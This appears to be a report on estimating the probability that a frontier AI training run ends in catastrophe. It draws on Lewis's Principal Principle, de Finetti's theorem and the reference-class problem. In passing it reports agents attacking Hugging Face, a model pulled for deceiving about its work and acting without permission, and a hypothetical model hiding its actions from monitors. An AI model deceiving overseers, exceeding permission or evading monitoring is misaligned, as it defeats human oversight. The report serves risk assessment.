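# Assigning Credences to Catastrophic Training Outcomes When the Chance Is Unobserved

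## Chance, credence and the hidden risk of a training run

A training run is one execution of the process that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further, including any actions the model takes during training, such as writing code or using outside software. A catastrophic training outcome is a specified large-scale harm that occurs during a run or that the resulting model causes later. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have to consider the possibility of such an outcome. Deciding how strongly to believe that a given run will have one is partly an engineering question, but it also involves the philosophy of probability and Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. The usual way to find a probability is to count how often something has happened, but that gives little help with something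 that has not happened yet.

In a fictional example, a developer has completed fifty training runs that its engineers regard as comparable, and nobody has observed a catastrophe after any of them. Before the fifty-first starts, the head of safety has to write down how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Hardly anyone would take fifty safe runs as proof that the next one cannot go wrong, so she can't just divide zero catastrophes by fifty runs and write down zero. She could write one in fifty or one in ten thousand, and she needs some reason to prefer one to the other.

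### What the number measures

The number she writes down is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Two people with different evidence can hold different credences in the same proposition without either making a mistake. A chance is the objective probability that a process produces an outcome, regardless of what anyone believes. In this report, θ (theta) is the chance that a training run ends in catastrophe.

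A coin of unknown bias shows the difference between chance and credence. Suppose a drawer holds ten identical-looking coins. Eight are fair, with a 0.5 chance of heads, and two have a hidden weight that raises the chance to 0.9. Ann takes one out without knowing which kind it is. Its chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.9, and that is a fact about the coin and the way she tosses it. Her credence that it will land heads depends on what she knows about the drawer.

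Frequency, the third quantity, is the share of actual tosses that come up heads. A fair coin gives exactly seven heads in ten tosses about 12% of the time, though its chance of heads is still one half. David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) makes the general point that if every toss in a series has the same chance of heads, and that chance is neither 0 nor 1, there is some chance of getting any frequency, so frequency and chance can differ. The developer's frequency is zero in fifty, which is evidence about θ, but θ may still be well above zero.

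Two details of Lewis's account of chance apply to training. First, the chance strictly belongs to the whole set-up. For a coin toss, that includes the tosser, the landing surface and the air as well as the coin. For a training run, it includes the model, the data, the barriers around the computers, the monitoring software and the people on call. Second, chance changes with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at eleven o'clock and chooses each turning by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the entrance, 26% half an hour later in a bad stretch, 78% at a quarter to twelve, and 100% on arrival. He takes "the" chance, when no time is named, to mean the chance at the start of the period in question, so θ is the chance just before the run begins. The chance of catastrophe may be far higher halfway through a run that is going badly, which is a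 good reason to watch the run, but the head of safety has to answer before it starts.

### Two rules of calculation

Almost everything that follows rests on two pieces of arithmetic. Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The law of total probability puts an overall probability together from its parts. If exactly one of the possibilities B₁, B₂ and so on must be true, then

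P(A) = P(B₁) × P(A given B₁) + P(B₂) × P(A given B₂) + …

Ann can use the second rule straight away. Before any toss, her credence is 0.8 that the coin is fair and 0.2 that it is weighted. This is her prior, the distribution of her credence before she takes an item of evidence into account. Her credence in heads is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58

No coin in the drawer has a chance of heads of 0.58. The figure describes Ann's position, and it would be a mistake to look for a coin that matches it. (She has also put chances, 0.5 and 0.9, in places meant for credences. What permits this is Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that credence should follow chance when one supposes the chance known.)

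She tosses the coin and it lands heads. The first rule now gives her credence that the coin is weighted:

P(weighted given heads) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

Ann's credence in the weighted coin has risen from 0.2 to about 0.31, and her new distribution is her posterior. This way of updating is called conditionalization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who becomes certain of new evidence, and learns nothing else, should give each statement the probability it previously had conditional on that evidence. Ann can then apply the law of total probability again, using the posterior in place of the prior, to get a credence of about 0.62 in heads on the next toss.

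If Ann had started with a credence of exactly zero in the weighted coin, a hundred heads in a row would have left it at zero, because zero times anything is zero. Lewis therefore considers it unreasonable to start with a credence of zero in any real possibility, since anyone who does will refuse to believe in it whatever the evidence. If the head of safety starts at zero, later evidence cannot correct that credence.

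### Randomness and ignorance

After more tosses, Ann would be nearly sure which kind of coin she holds, but she would still not know how the next toss will land. Engineers call the uncertainty that remains aleatory (randomness) and the uncertainty that the tosses remove epistemic (ignorance).

Definitions differ on where to draw the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The University of Waterloo's page *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* defines aleatory uncertainty as variability in the population under study that nobody can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty as any lack of information about a model's parameters, variables or structure. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.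 The second definition suits training runs better because what looks like luck to today's engineers, such as which of two similar runs produces a deceptive model, might become predictable once somebody understands the process. The uncertainty would then count as epistemic instead of aleatory.

Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty usually occur together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind pressing on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its long-term pattern only from historical data, so their description of that pattern is also uncertain and improves as the data accumulate. Earthquake specialists have built a procedure around the distinction. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee insisted on treating the two separately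 and on showing the epistemic part in full to the people who use the results. Much of the effort in a seismic hazard study, perhaps most, would go into handling uncertainty.

Even if the head of safety has to report only one number, her credences over the possible values of θ, the chance of a catastrophe on a run, matter because they affect whether she should investigate before starting. Suppose, for illustration, that she is certain θ is 0.01. Her credence in a catastrophe on the next run is then 0.01, and further study of the set-up as it stands will not help. Suppose instead that she has a credence of 0.9 that θ is 0 and 0.1 that θ is 0.1. By the law of total probability, her credence in a catastrophe on the next run is again 0.01. But in this case an investigation could reveal that the process is harmless or that it is ten times as dangerous as the number she reports would imply, so it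 would be worth considerable effort to find out before starting.

The two cases also imply different risks over many runs. If θ stays the same from run to run and the runs are independent, certainty that θ is 0.01 implies a credence of about 39% in at least one catastrophe over the next fifty runs. Divided belief implies only about 10%, because most of the credence is on θ being zero. Someone with divided belief who calculated the long-run risk from the single-run figure as if θ were known would therefore overstate it about fourfold.

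### Why nobody can observe the chance

Ann can easily learn more by tossing again, but a developer has few frontier runs to learn from, and even fifty would reveal little about a small chance. If θ were 1 in 1,000 on every run, a developer would get fifty clean runs in a row about 95% of the time. If θ were 1 in 100, it would still get them about 60% of the time, so a clean record would be unsurprising in either case. Thousands of further runs would separate the two hypotheses, but it would not be sensible to order them for that purpose when each might cause the catastrophe.

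With no catastrophe on record, the fictional developer has neither a numerator for estimating a frequency nor a case to examine. Its staff therefore do not know what the warning signs look like, or which of their precautions prevented something and which had no effect. An engineer who studies wind, by contrast, can examine past storms to learn how the worst of them built up and which buildings stood.

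A record of fifty training runs may also provide less evidence than fifty tosses of Ann's coin. Successive runs differ in scale and method, so the record is closer to fifty different coins, each tossed once. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) names "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the obstacle to arguing about the safety of AI models as rigorously as people do in aviation or nuclear power. Precautions also change between runs. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had restructured its research systems with sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), further isolation through virtual machines, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. On Lewis's understanding of a set-up, runs before and after those changes need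 not have the same chance of catastrophe, even if the model and the data were identical. The later run may be safer because of the barriers or more dangerous because its model is more capable, and the earlier record does not settle which.

A catastrophe may also appear only after a run ends, because the definition of a catastrophic training outcome includes harm that the finished model causes. A run that ended last month without apparent harm may therefore still prove catastrophic. Lesser faults already come to light after training. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes remarks to the *Wall Street Journal* in which the company's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pressed ahead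 with tasks without asking permission. These faults were far from catastrophic and the tests caught them, but before the tests, a developer counting completed runs would have had no reason to mark this one differently from the rest. The most recent runs in any record are also likely to be the most like the next one, yet their effects have had the least time to appear.

If a catastrophe destroyed the developer, or everyone who might keep count, no one would be left to enter it in the table. Any surviving table would therefore show only clean runs, whatever the value of θ. A disaster that left the developer in business would still appear in the table, so how much evidence a clean record provides depends partly on which catastrophe the head of safety has in mind.

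### From an argument to a number

These questions have recently become practical. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them in terms of whether a system is safe to deploy, but a safety case for training has to be made before the finished model exists. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that models had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In December its chief executive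 and its president proposed more broadly that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold, though they left open how anyone would enforce the limits (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described a safety case for AI as a structured rationale that the systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, intended to inform decisions about training as well as deployment. Such an argument contains a probability whether or not its writers state one. "Unlikely" could mean one in twenty or one in a million, and a board that would start the run at one in a million might well refuse at one in twenty.

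To reach a figure, the head of safety first has to specify the outcome closely enough that two people would agree on whether it had occurred, and ask whether it is the sort of thing that has a chance at all. She can then average over the chances it might have, using a model of where the chance comes from and how it varies between runs. She updates this model on the fifty clean runs and on whatever her engineers can measure. Because the model and the safety argument may be wrong, she has to correct the result for error. She can then compare it with other forecasts, including the published probabilities of AI catastrophe, and report a number or a range to whoever decides whether the run goes ahead.

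## Specifying the outcome and deciding whether it has a chance

Suppose the fictional developer releases the model from its fifty-first run, and eight months later a criminal gang uses it to disable a hospital network and forty patients die. One engineer calls this a catastrophe caused by the run. Another thinks forty deaths are too few to count as one, and somebody else points out that the gang could have used a rival's model. If the head of safety had written down a credence in "this run goes catastrophically wrong", nobody could now tell whether that statement was true.

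So before she gives a number, she needs a proposition that will turn out plainly true or plainly false. She might write: "The run that starts on 1 March causes at least 1,000 deaths, or at least $10 billion of damage, within three years of its start." (These figures are illustrative, like all the others for this developer.)

Raising the threshold of harm can only lower θ or leave it unchanged, because every event that kills a million people also kills a thousand. Two forecasters who report 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 may therefore agree about the run and differ only about how many deaths make a catastrophe.

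The developer has to define "causes" more precisely. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the run, but under that test the run would not count as a cause if the gang could have used a rival model. She could instead count any harm for which the model's outputs or actions were a necessary step in the events that actually led to it. She also has to decide whether to count harm from models derived from hers, since a thief might steal the finished model and train it further, or another company might train a new model on its answers. She could reasonably include the stolen copy and exclude the new model, as long as she decides before the run starts.

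The three-year window allows for harm that emerges after release, but no run can pass this test until its three years are up.

She also has to choose a unit. Let θ be 0.001 for each run, and suppose that the developer needs four runs to produce one model. If the runs go wrong independently, the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is

1 − (1 − θ)⁴ = 1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.004

or 0.4% per model. With twenty runs a year, the same calculation gives about 2% per year. A board that tolerates at most 1% a year could therefore approve ten such runs but not twenty, even though each of them carries a risk of only 0.1%. Independence matters here too. If all twenty runs share a piece of code with a possible hidden flaw, so that either all of them go wrong or none does, the yearly chance is 0.1%, the same as for a single run.

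The reported risk per run depends on how "run" is defined. An engineer could divide a long run into ten stages, call each one a run and report about a tenth of the risk for each, without reducing the total risk. The head of safety therefore counts a restart after a hardware failure as part of the original run. If she reports a yearly figure, she should also say whether she counts a catastrophe in the year the run began or the year the harm occurred.

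### The start, middle and end of a run

The proposition now keeps the same wording, but its chance changes as the run proceeds, like the chance of reaching the centre of Lewis's labyrinth. Lewis calls the chance at the beginning of an interval the "endpoint chance", and θ is an endpoint chance.

Imagine that by the middle of the run there is a 1% chance that the model will have learned to hide some of its actions from the monitoring software. If it has, the chance of catastrophe is then 8%. If it has not, the chance is 0.02%. By the law of total probability,

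θ = 0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.001

At the midpoint, the chance is therefore either eighty times θ or a fifth of θ, though the engineers may not be able to tell which. The 8% already accounts for the possibility that somebody notices the problem and stops the run. If a developer installs better alarms and will act on them, it lowers θ before the run begins.

The chance of catastrophe does not fall to zero when training finishes, because the model can still do harm after release. It might come close to zero if the developer deleted the model then. Lewis holds that the past is no longer chancy, so after the three years are over, the chance stays at 0 or 1.

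Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, rejects the idea that an event's chance becomes 0 or 1 once the outcome is settled. He attaches a chance to a kind of set-up, so a fair coin tossed yesterday had a chance of one half of landing heads, and that is still its chance today. He imagines writing down the result of such a toss and then offering you a bet on it. You could sensibly bet on either side at even odds, though you would be foolish to let him choose the side. A training run that finished overnight, and whose logs nobody has opened, is in the same position. Lewis would now put the chance that it did harm at 0 or 1, while Hoefer would leave the chance unchanged. On either view, the head of safety should keep her credence until she learns something about what happened during the run.

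### Whether a run with a fixed result has a chance

The way computers work gives a reason to doubt that θ can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Training software gets its randomness from a pseudo-random number generator, which uses ordinary arithmetic to produce numbers that look random. A starting number, the seed, determines everything the generator produces, which can include the model's initial settings and the order in which it sees its data. In principle, the same code, data, seed and hardware will produce the same model every time. Real clusters often don't, because their chips may add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. A catastrophe would also depend on people and networks outside the cluster. But if none of this varied, the result would be settled before the run began, and θ would seem to be either 0 or 1.

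Even if a training run were deterministic, people might not be able to predict its result. Adlam (2022), in *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution*, distinguishes determinism, which concerns how the world is, from predictability, which concerns what people can find out about it. There may be no practical way to find out exactly what a large training run will produce except to carry it out.

Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, quotes Lewis and Karl Popper as holding that determinism rules out chances other than 0 and 1. Lewis extended the claim to any "deterministic enclaves" in an otherwise chancy world, and a perfectly repeatable training run would be one of these. Neither argued for it at length, so Loewer supplies an argument. Someone who knew the laws of nature and the complete initial state of the universe could work out every other fact, so there would be no further fact for a chance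 to describe, and probabilities would only measure ignorance. Loewer rejects this conclusion because classical physics, whose laws are deterministic, explains why an ice cube melts in warm water by showing that melting is overwhelmingly probable. The probability could not explain the melting if it only measured our ignorance.

We can compare the main accounts of chance using two imaginary runs with the same recipe, meaning the same code, data, hardware and precautions. The recipe accepts any of a million seeds, and 1,000 of them lead to catastrophe. Run A's seed is already in the settings file, while the developer will draw run B's seed at launch.

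On a single-case propensity account, a chance is the strength of a particular situation's tendency to produce an outcome. If the laws determine whether the outcome occurs, the tendency is either complete or absent, so run A has a θ of 0 or 1. Run B's θ depends on the source of its seed. If the developer uses a radioactive source, and radioactive decay is truly indeterministic, θ is 1 in 1,000. If the developer uses the computer's clock, and the clock reading at launch is determined in advance, θ is again 0 or 1. It would be odd for a safety assessment to depend on this difference, since no engineer could use it. More generally, Loewer (2000), in *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, finds it mysterious why such a tendency, which is logically separate from the events themselves, should guide anyone's beliefs about those events.

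Humean accounts, named after David Hume, treat chances as facts about the overall pattern of what happens, so they don't need hidden tendencies. In Lewis's version, the chances are those given by the best system, the description of the world that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with the facts. For a million coin tosses, a complete list of results is informative but very long, while "independent tosses, each with a chance of one half" is short and may fit the results well. Loewer adds a probability distribution over the universe's initial conditions to the deterministic laws. The distribution adds a lot of information and little complexity, so he thinks it belongs in the best system, and chances between 0 and 1 follow from it.

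For run B, such a distribution could give a θ of 1 in 1,000 even if the seed came from the clock. For run A, θ would be 1 in 1,000 given only the recipe, but 0 or 1 given both the recipe and the seed. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) describes deterministic chance as an open problem for anyone who rejects the Humean view of laws.

Hoefer's account is also Humean, but he doesn't require everyday chances to follow from the laws of physics. He accepts that someone who knew the complete starting conditions and the laws would have a better guide than the chance, but he sees no reason why that should abolish the chance. A roulette wheel with 43 slots would give each slot a chance of 1 in 43 even if nobody had ever built one, because such wheels follow a pattern we understand. Drawing a seed is much like spinning a wheel with a million slots, so run B has a θ of 1 in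 1,000. Run A could have the same chance as an instance of the recipe, and also a chance of 0 or 1 as an instance of the recipe with that particular seed.

Hoefer's account less clearly provides a chance for frontier runs in general. In his example, the 09:37 train may have a chance of arriving within three minutes of schedule if its arrival times scatter randomly around a stable average. If it is nearly always late on Fridays and punctual on Mondays, and even that pattern keeps shifting, he thinks it probably has no such chance, although one could still calculate how often it was on time. Frontier runs look more like the erratic train, since the methods keep changing and nobody understands training as well as we understand roulette wheels. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, bases chances in deterministic worlds on the probabilistic laws of the special sciences (those other than fundamental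 physics), but nobody has established such a law for training catastrophes.

*Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* (Myrvold 2010) starts from what the mathematician Henri Poincaré called the method of arbitrary functions. On a chart of every combination of speed and spin with which someone might toss a coin, the combinations that give heads form narrow bands, and those that give tails form the bands between them. Two people may have quite different beliefs about how hard the coin will be tossed, but as long as neither can narrow the toss down to a single band, both should arrive at a credence of about one half in heads. According to the *Review of Myrvold Beyond Chance and Credence*, epistemic chances depend both on what we know and on how the physical system behaves.

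This works well for run B if the dangerous seeds are scattered among the harmless ones. Engineers who can't tell which seeds are dangerous should all arrive at a probability near 1 in 1,000 once they know how many dangerous seeds there are, even if they disagree about which seed will come up. It also works for run A if nobody has looked in the settings file. But if the head of safety has read the seed, she is no longer uncertain about the starting point. She lacks only the months of computation that would give her the answer, and it is unclear that Myrvold's method gives her a chance between 0 and 1.

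This dispute need not change the number she reports. If she thinks that θ for run A must be 0 or 1, and has a credence of 0.001 that it is 1, she reports the same number as if she were certain that θ is 0.001. The dispute matters more for what she could learn by repeating the run. Repeating it with the same seed would produce the same model every time, but she could learn how often the recipe goes wrong by running it with a hundred fresh seeds.

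On any of these accounts, drawing a fresh seed adds chance only if the seed affects the outcome. It may not, because the recipe may be such that every seed leads to catastrophe or none does. Measured variation between seeds is evidence about how much the seed matters. The head of safety can avoid much of this problem by defining θ as the whole recipe's chance of catastrophe before anyone draws a seed.

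### Reasoning without a belief in chance

Some philosophers doubt that objective chances exist. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, accept that some set-ups produce fairly stable frequencies but question whether nature also contains chances. Radioactive decay is the standard example of a chance that physicists can simply measure, but Brown and Ben Porath show that measuring it takes a lot of judgement. Laboratories have measured the half-life of carbon-14 since 1946. Researchers now discard the results up to 1961, which ranged from 4,700 to 7,200 years, and the current figure of 5,700 ± 30 years is a weighted average across laboratories. For the neutron, the two standard methods still disagree by four standard deviations.

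The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti denied that objective chances exist. In the 1930s he proved a theorem that lets people who agree with him use much the same mathematics as everyone else. It applies to anyone whose credences about a series of outcomes are exchangeable, which means that their credence in any particular sequence depends only on how many outcomes of each kind it contains.

Ann's credences about the coin from her drawer are exchangeable. Before she tosses it, her credence in heads, heads, tails is

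0.8 × 0.5³ + 0.2 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.0162 = 0.1162

and she has the same credence in heads, tails, heads and in tails, heads, heads. The tosses are not independent for her, since each head makes her more confident that the coin is weighted and will land heads again. But the order makes no difference.

De Finetti proved the converse. If someone's credences about an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes are exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

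P(a particular sequence with k catastrophes in n runs) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

The integral is an average over possible values of θ, weighted by F. In Ann's case, F puts a weight of 0.8 on θ = 0.5 and 0.2 on θ = 0.9. Someone with exchangeable credences therefore reasons as if she had taken a coin of unknown bias from a drawer, though she doesn't have to believe that either exists. For her, θ is the frequency that an endless series would approach, and F describes her credences about that frequency.

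The series has to be endless, or she must at least be willing to extend it to any length. Suppose she knows that exactly one of two lottery tickets will win. Her credences are exchangeable if she gives win-lose and lose-win one half each. But no distribution over an unknown chance can reproduce them, because any such distribution would give some credence to both tickets winning or both losing.

A more serious difficulty is that credences about frontier training runs may not be exchangeable. To check hers, the head of safety can ask whether a catastrophe in run 3 would surprise her as much as one in run 50. If run 3 trained a small model with no outside access and run 50 trained a far more capable one that could use the internet, she would surely be more surprised by a catastrophe in run 3. Her credences then depend on the order of the runs, and she can no longer use the theorem to justify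 treating them all as draws with a single unknown θ. Changes of regime between runs, such as new barriers, have the same effect. A catastrophe would also change what came after it, because the developer would rebuild its precautions or stop training.

She may still regard some runs as interchangeable, such as those of similar scale with similar precautions. De Finetti later developed a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, for cases like this. It allows a separate unknown θ for each group of runs, and runs in one group can still provide evidence about the others.

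### Which runs to compare it with

Deciding how to group the runs brings up an older difficulty, the reference-class problem. Any single event belongs to many classes, and the outcome may have a different frequency in each. The developer has no catastrophes to count, so take a lesser incident, in which a model reaches a computer outside its sandbox during training. The fifty-first run will have internet access and will use the new barriers, and it will be larger than any run before it. These are its illustrative reference classes:

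| Class of runs | Runs | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs in an industry database | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| The developer's comparable runs | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Its runs with internet access | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Its runs behind the new barriers | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Its runs at the new scale | 0 | 0 | None |

Hoefer discusses the same problem in medicine. There may be an objective chance that a 39-year-old woman will develop breast cancer within a year, and different chances for women of that age who have breastfed and those who have not. He argues that all of these can be objective chances, as long as the frequencies behind them are stable. A doctor should use the more specific figure if they know whether the patient has breastfed, and the general one otherwise.

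By that reasoning, the head of safety should prefer the narrower classes, since she knows the run will have internet access. But eight runs are far too few to show a stable rate, and the class of runs behind the new barriers is almost as small and supports moving her estimate in the opposite direction. If she keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only the run she is asking about.

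The head of safety can take more than one row into account. In *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories*, Steeger (2018) treats a chance as, at a minimum, our best estimate of how often an outcome occurs in repeated observations of a given sort. So someone who is unsure which sort of observation she is making is also unsure of the chance, as Ann was with the coin from her drawer. The head of safety is similarly unsure about her run but, unlike Ann, has not been told the chance for each sort. Her doubts about where the run belongs become part of her uncertainty about θ, and she can divide her credence among the possible values.

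## Averaging over the possible chances: the Principal Principle

After the head of safety has divided her credence among the possible values of θ, she still needs a single credence that the run will end in catastrophe. Ann got her credence in heads by multiplying each possible chance of heads by her credence in that chance and adding the products. The rules of probability alone do not justify this step, because they allow someone to be certain that a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads and still have a credence of only 0.2 that it will. Lewis thought this combination was unreasonable, and in 1980 he stated a rule that forbids it. He called the rule the Principal Principle because it seemed to him to capture everything we know about chance.

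He leads up to it with four questions about a coin that someone will toss at noon today. In the first, you are sure that the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else that matters. Your credence in heads should obviously be 50%.

In the second question you are just as sure that the chance of heads is 50%, but you also know that the coin's weight is off-centre, that it came up heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that duplicates of it have come up heads about 90% of the time in thousands of tosses. Lewis's answer is still 50%. This evidence could raise your credence in heads only by making you doubt that the chance is 50%, and you don't doubt it. He concedes that you might be unreasonably stubborn to stay sure, but we can still ask what a stubborn person should believe about the toss. Similarly, someone who condemns all robbery can consistently add that robbers should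 at least rob only the rich.

The third question is set in the afternoon. You are still sure that the chance of heads was 50% just before noon, but a fairly reliable witness has told you that the coin landed heads. Your credence in heads should now be close to 100%, because the report is evidence about the result itself.

In the last question you have no such report, and you don't know the chance. You have a credence of 27% that it is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be

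0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62

or 62%, even though you are certain that the chance is not 62%.

### The rule and its symbols

Lewis's general rule is

C(A | X and E) = x

where the vertical bar means "given".

| Symbol | Meaning | In the developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| C | A reasonable initial credence function: credences that someone could reasonably have before getting any evidence | The head of safety's starting point |
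| A | The proposition in question | The fifty-first run ends in catastrophe, as she has defined it |
| x | Any number from 0 to 1 | 0.001, for example |
| X | The proposition that the chance of A at a time t is x | θ, the chance just before the run starts, is 0.001 |
| E | Any evidence that is admissible at t and compatible with X | What her engineers know before the run starts |

So if she supposes that θ is 0.001, and all her evidence is admissible, her credence in a catastrophe on that supposition should be 0.001. Lewis does not say exactly what makes a set of starting credences reasonable, and two reasonable people may begin with very different opinions about θ. But if they suppose the same value for θ, they have to agree on how likely the run is to end in catastrophe.

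The averaging formula follows in two steps. Let X₁ be the proposition that θ is x₁, X₂ the proposition that θ is x₂, and so on, with exactly one of them true. The law of total probability gives

C(A | E) = C(X₁ | E) × C(A | X₁ and E) + C(X₂ | E) × C(A | X₂ and E) + …

The principle then lets her replace C(A | X₁ and E) with x₁, C(A | X₂ and E) with x₂, and so on:

C(A | E) = C(X₁ | E) × x₁ + C(X₂ | E) × x₂ + …

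The right-hand side is the expected chance, which is the average of the possible chances, each weighted by her credence that it is the true one. If θ can take any value in a continuous range, the sum becomes an integral.

The formula assumes that the head of safety's list of chances is complete. When Lewis applies it to a series of tosses, he assumes that the credence left over for other possibilities is small enough to ignore. She may not be able to assume that, since frontier runs might be too irregular to have a chance of catastrophe, like Hoefer's erratic train. If she has a credence of 0.02 that θ does not exist, she also needs a credence in catastrophe for that case, which she cannot get from the principle. If that credence is 0.01, she has to add 0.0002 to her total.

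### Why nobody has to match an unknown chance

The principle is easy to misread as an instruction to make your credence equal to the true chance. Lewis shows that this instruction rests on a fallacy, and you couldn't follow it without knowing the true chance.

In his rule, x is a quantified variable, so the rule covers every number from 0 to 1. You may replace x with 0.001 or 0.1, but not with the phrase "the chance of catastrophe". If you did, X would become the trivially true proposition that the chance of catastrophe equals the chance of catastrophe. Supposing it would add nothing to what you already believe, so the rule would require your actual credence to equal the actual chance. If θ were in fact 0.1, the head of safety would need a credence of 0.1 in catastrophe even if all her evidence pointed to one in a million.

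Lewis compares this to a mistake about the number of planets, which astronomers then put at nine. Whether a given number is nine could not have been otherwise. It does not follow that there had to be nine planets, because "the number of planets" would have referred to a different number if the solar system had formed differently. "The chance of catastrophe" likewise refers to different numbers depending on what the world is like.

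The distinction would affect how an inquiry judged her afterwards. Suppose the run ends in catastrophe and investigators establish that θ was 0.1, when she had reported a credence of 0.001. The gap alone does not show that she reasoned badly. Her critics would have to argue that her evidence at the time warranted more credence in high values of θ.

### Admissible evidence and resilience

Evidence is admissible if it affects your credence in an outcome only by affecting your credence about the outcome's chance. Lewis compares this to a murder case in which the suspect's fingerprints are on the trigger. Once the jury knows that the suspect fired the gun, the fingerprints add nothing to the case against him. Lewis doesn't strictly define admissibility, but he names two kinds of evidence that are generally admissible.

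One is the history of the world up to the time in question. Just before a coin toss, this includes all earlier tosses and every detail of the coin, the tosser and the surroundings, however hard to find out. For the developer, it includes the logs of the fifty earlier runs, the code and the state of the barriers.

Information about how chances depend on history is also admissible, such as the fact that a coin with a certain structure would be fair. Before the run starts, the head of safety can use the claim that if the model had learned to hide its actions by the midpoint, the chance of catastrophe would then be 8%. But if somebody who could see the future told her that the chance at the midpoint will be 8%, she would be learning how the first half of the run went, which is inadmissible. In Bradley's *Chance as a Guide to Life*, rain over the last three days is admissible evidence about rain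 tomorrow, while the fact that everyone will be carrying umbrellas tomorrow is not. Inadmissible evidence needs a different rule.

Bradley also thinks that Lewis's description counts too much evidence as admissible. Suppose your chance of surviving an operation is 95%, but 50% conditional on your being allergic to one of the drugs. Your allergy seems admissible on Lewis's test, since it is a fact about the past and bears on your survival through the chances. Under Lewis's rule, your credence would then stay at 95% when you learned of the allergy, but it should clearly drop to 50%. Bradley concludes that evidence is admissible only if the chances make it independent of the outcome. A defender of Lewis could answer that if you already have the allergy, your chance of survival is 50% and always was, even if the surgeon told you it was 95%. On that view, a flaw already in the training code affects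 θ before anyone finds it, and an engineer who reports it is correcting the head of safety's opinion about θ.

When you are certain of a chance, no admissible evidence can shift your credence in the outcome, as in the second question about the coin. Lewis calls your uncertainty about the outcome resilient in this case, a term he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A credence averaged over several possible chances is much less stable, because evidence that favours one of them will move the average.

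### A prior with three possible chances

Before she takes the fifty clean runs into account, suppose the head of safety considers three values of θ. All the figures are illustrative.

| Possible θ | Her credence in it | Contribution to her credence in catastrophe | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.00009% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.009% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 92% |
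| **All** | **100%** | **about 0.109%** | |

Her credence in a catastrophe is therefore about 0.109%, or roughly 1 in 900. More than nine-tenths of it comes from a hypothesis to which she gives only 1% credence. Her credence in a catastrophe is more than a thousand times the median chance, weighted by her credence, which is one in a million.

That makes the small numbers in the table more important than they look. If she halved her credence in the worst hypothesis, from 1% to 0.5%, and moved the other half-point to the safest one, the total would fall to about 0.059%. Few people can confidently say whether their credence is 1% or 0.5%, yet the choice nearly halves the answer. If she instead decided that the safest hypothesis meant no risk at all, the total would barely change. She should spend most of her effort on the hypothesis she finds least plausible, and she should not round its 1%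 down to zero.

The median would be the wrong credence for her to report, although many people feel that it describes her opinion better than the mean does, because she is 90% sure that the run is extremely safe. Suppose a million developers have the same evidence, and their values of θ are spread in the proportions she believes. About 900,000 of them face a chance of one in a million, and together they can expect about one catastrophe. Another 90,000 face a chance of one in 1,000 and can expect 90. The remaining 10,000 face a chance of one in ten and can expect 1,000. The total is about 1,091 catastrophes, but the median would have led them to expect one.

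### The objection that means mislead

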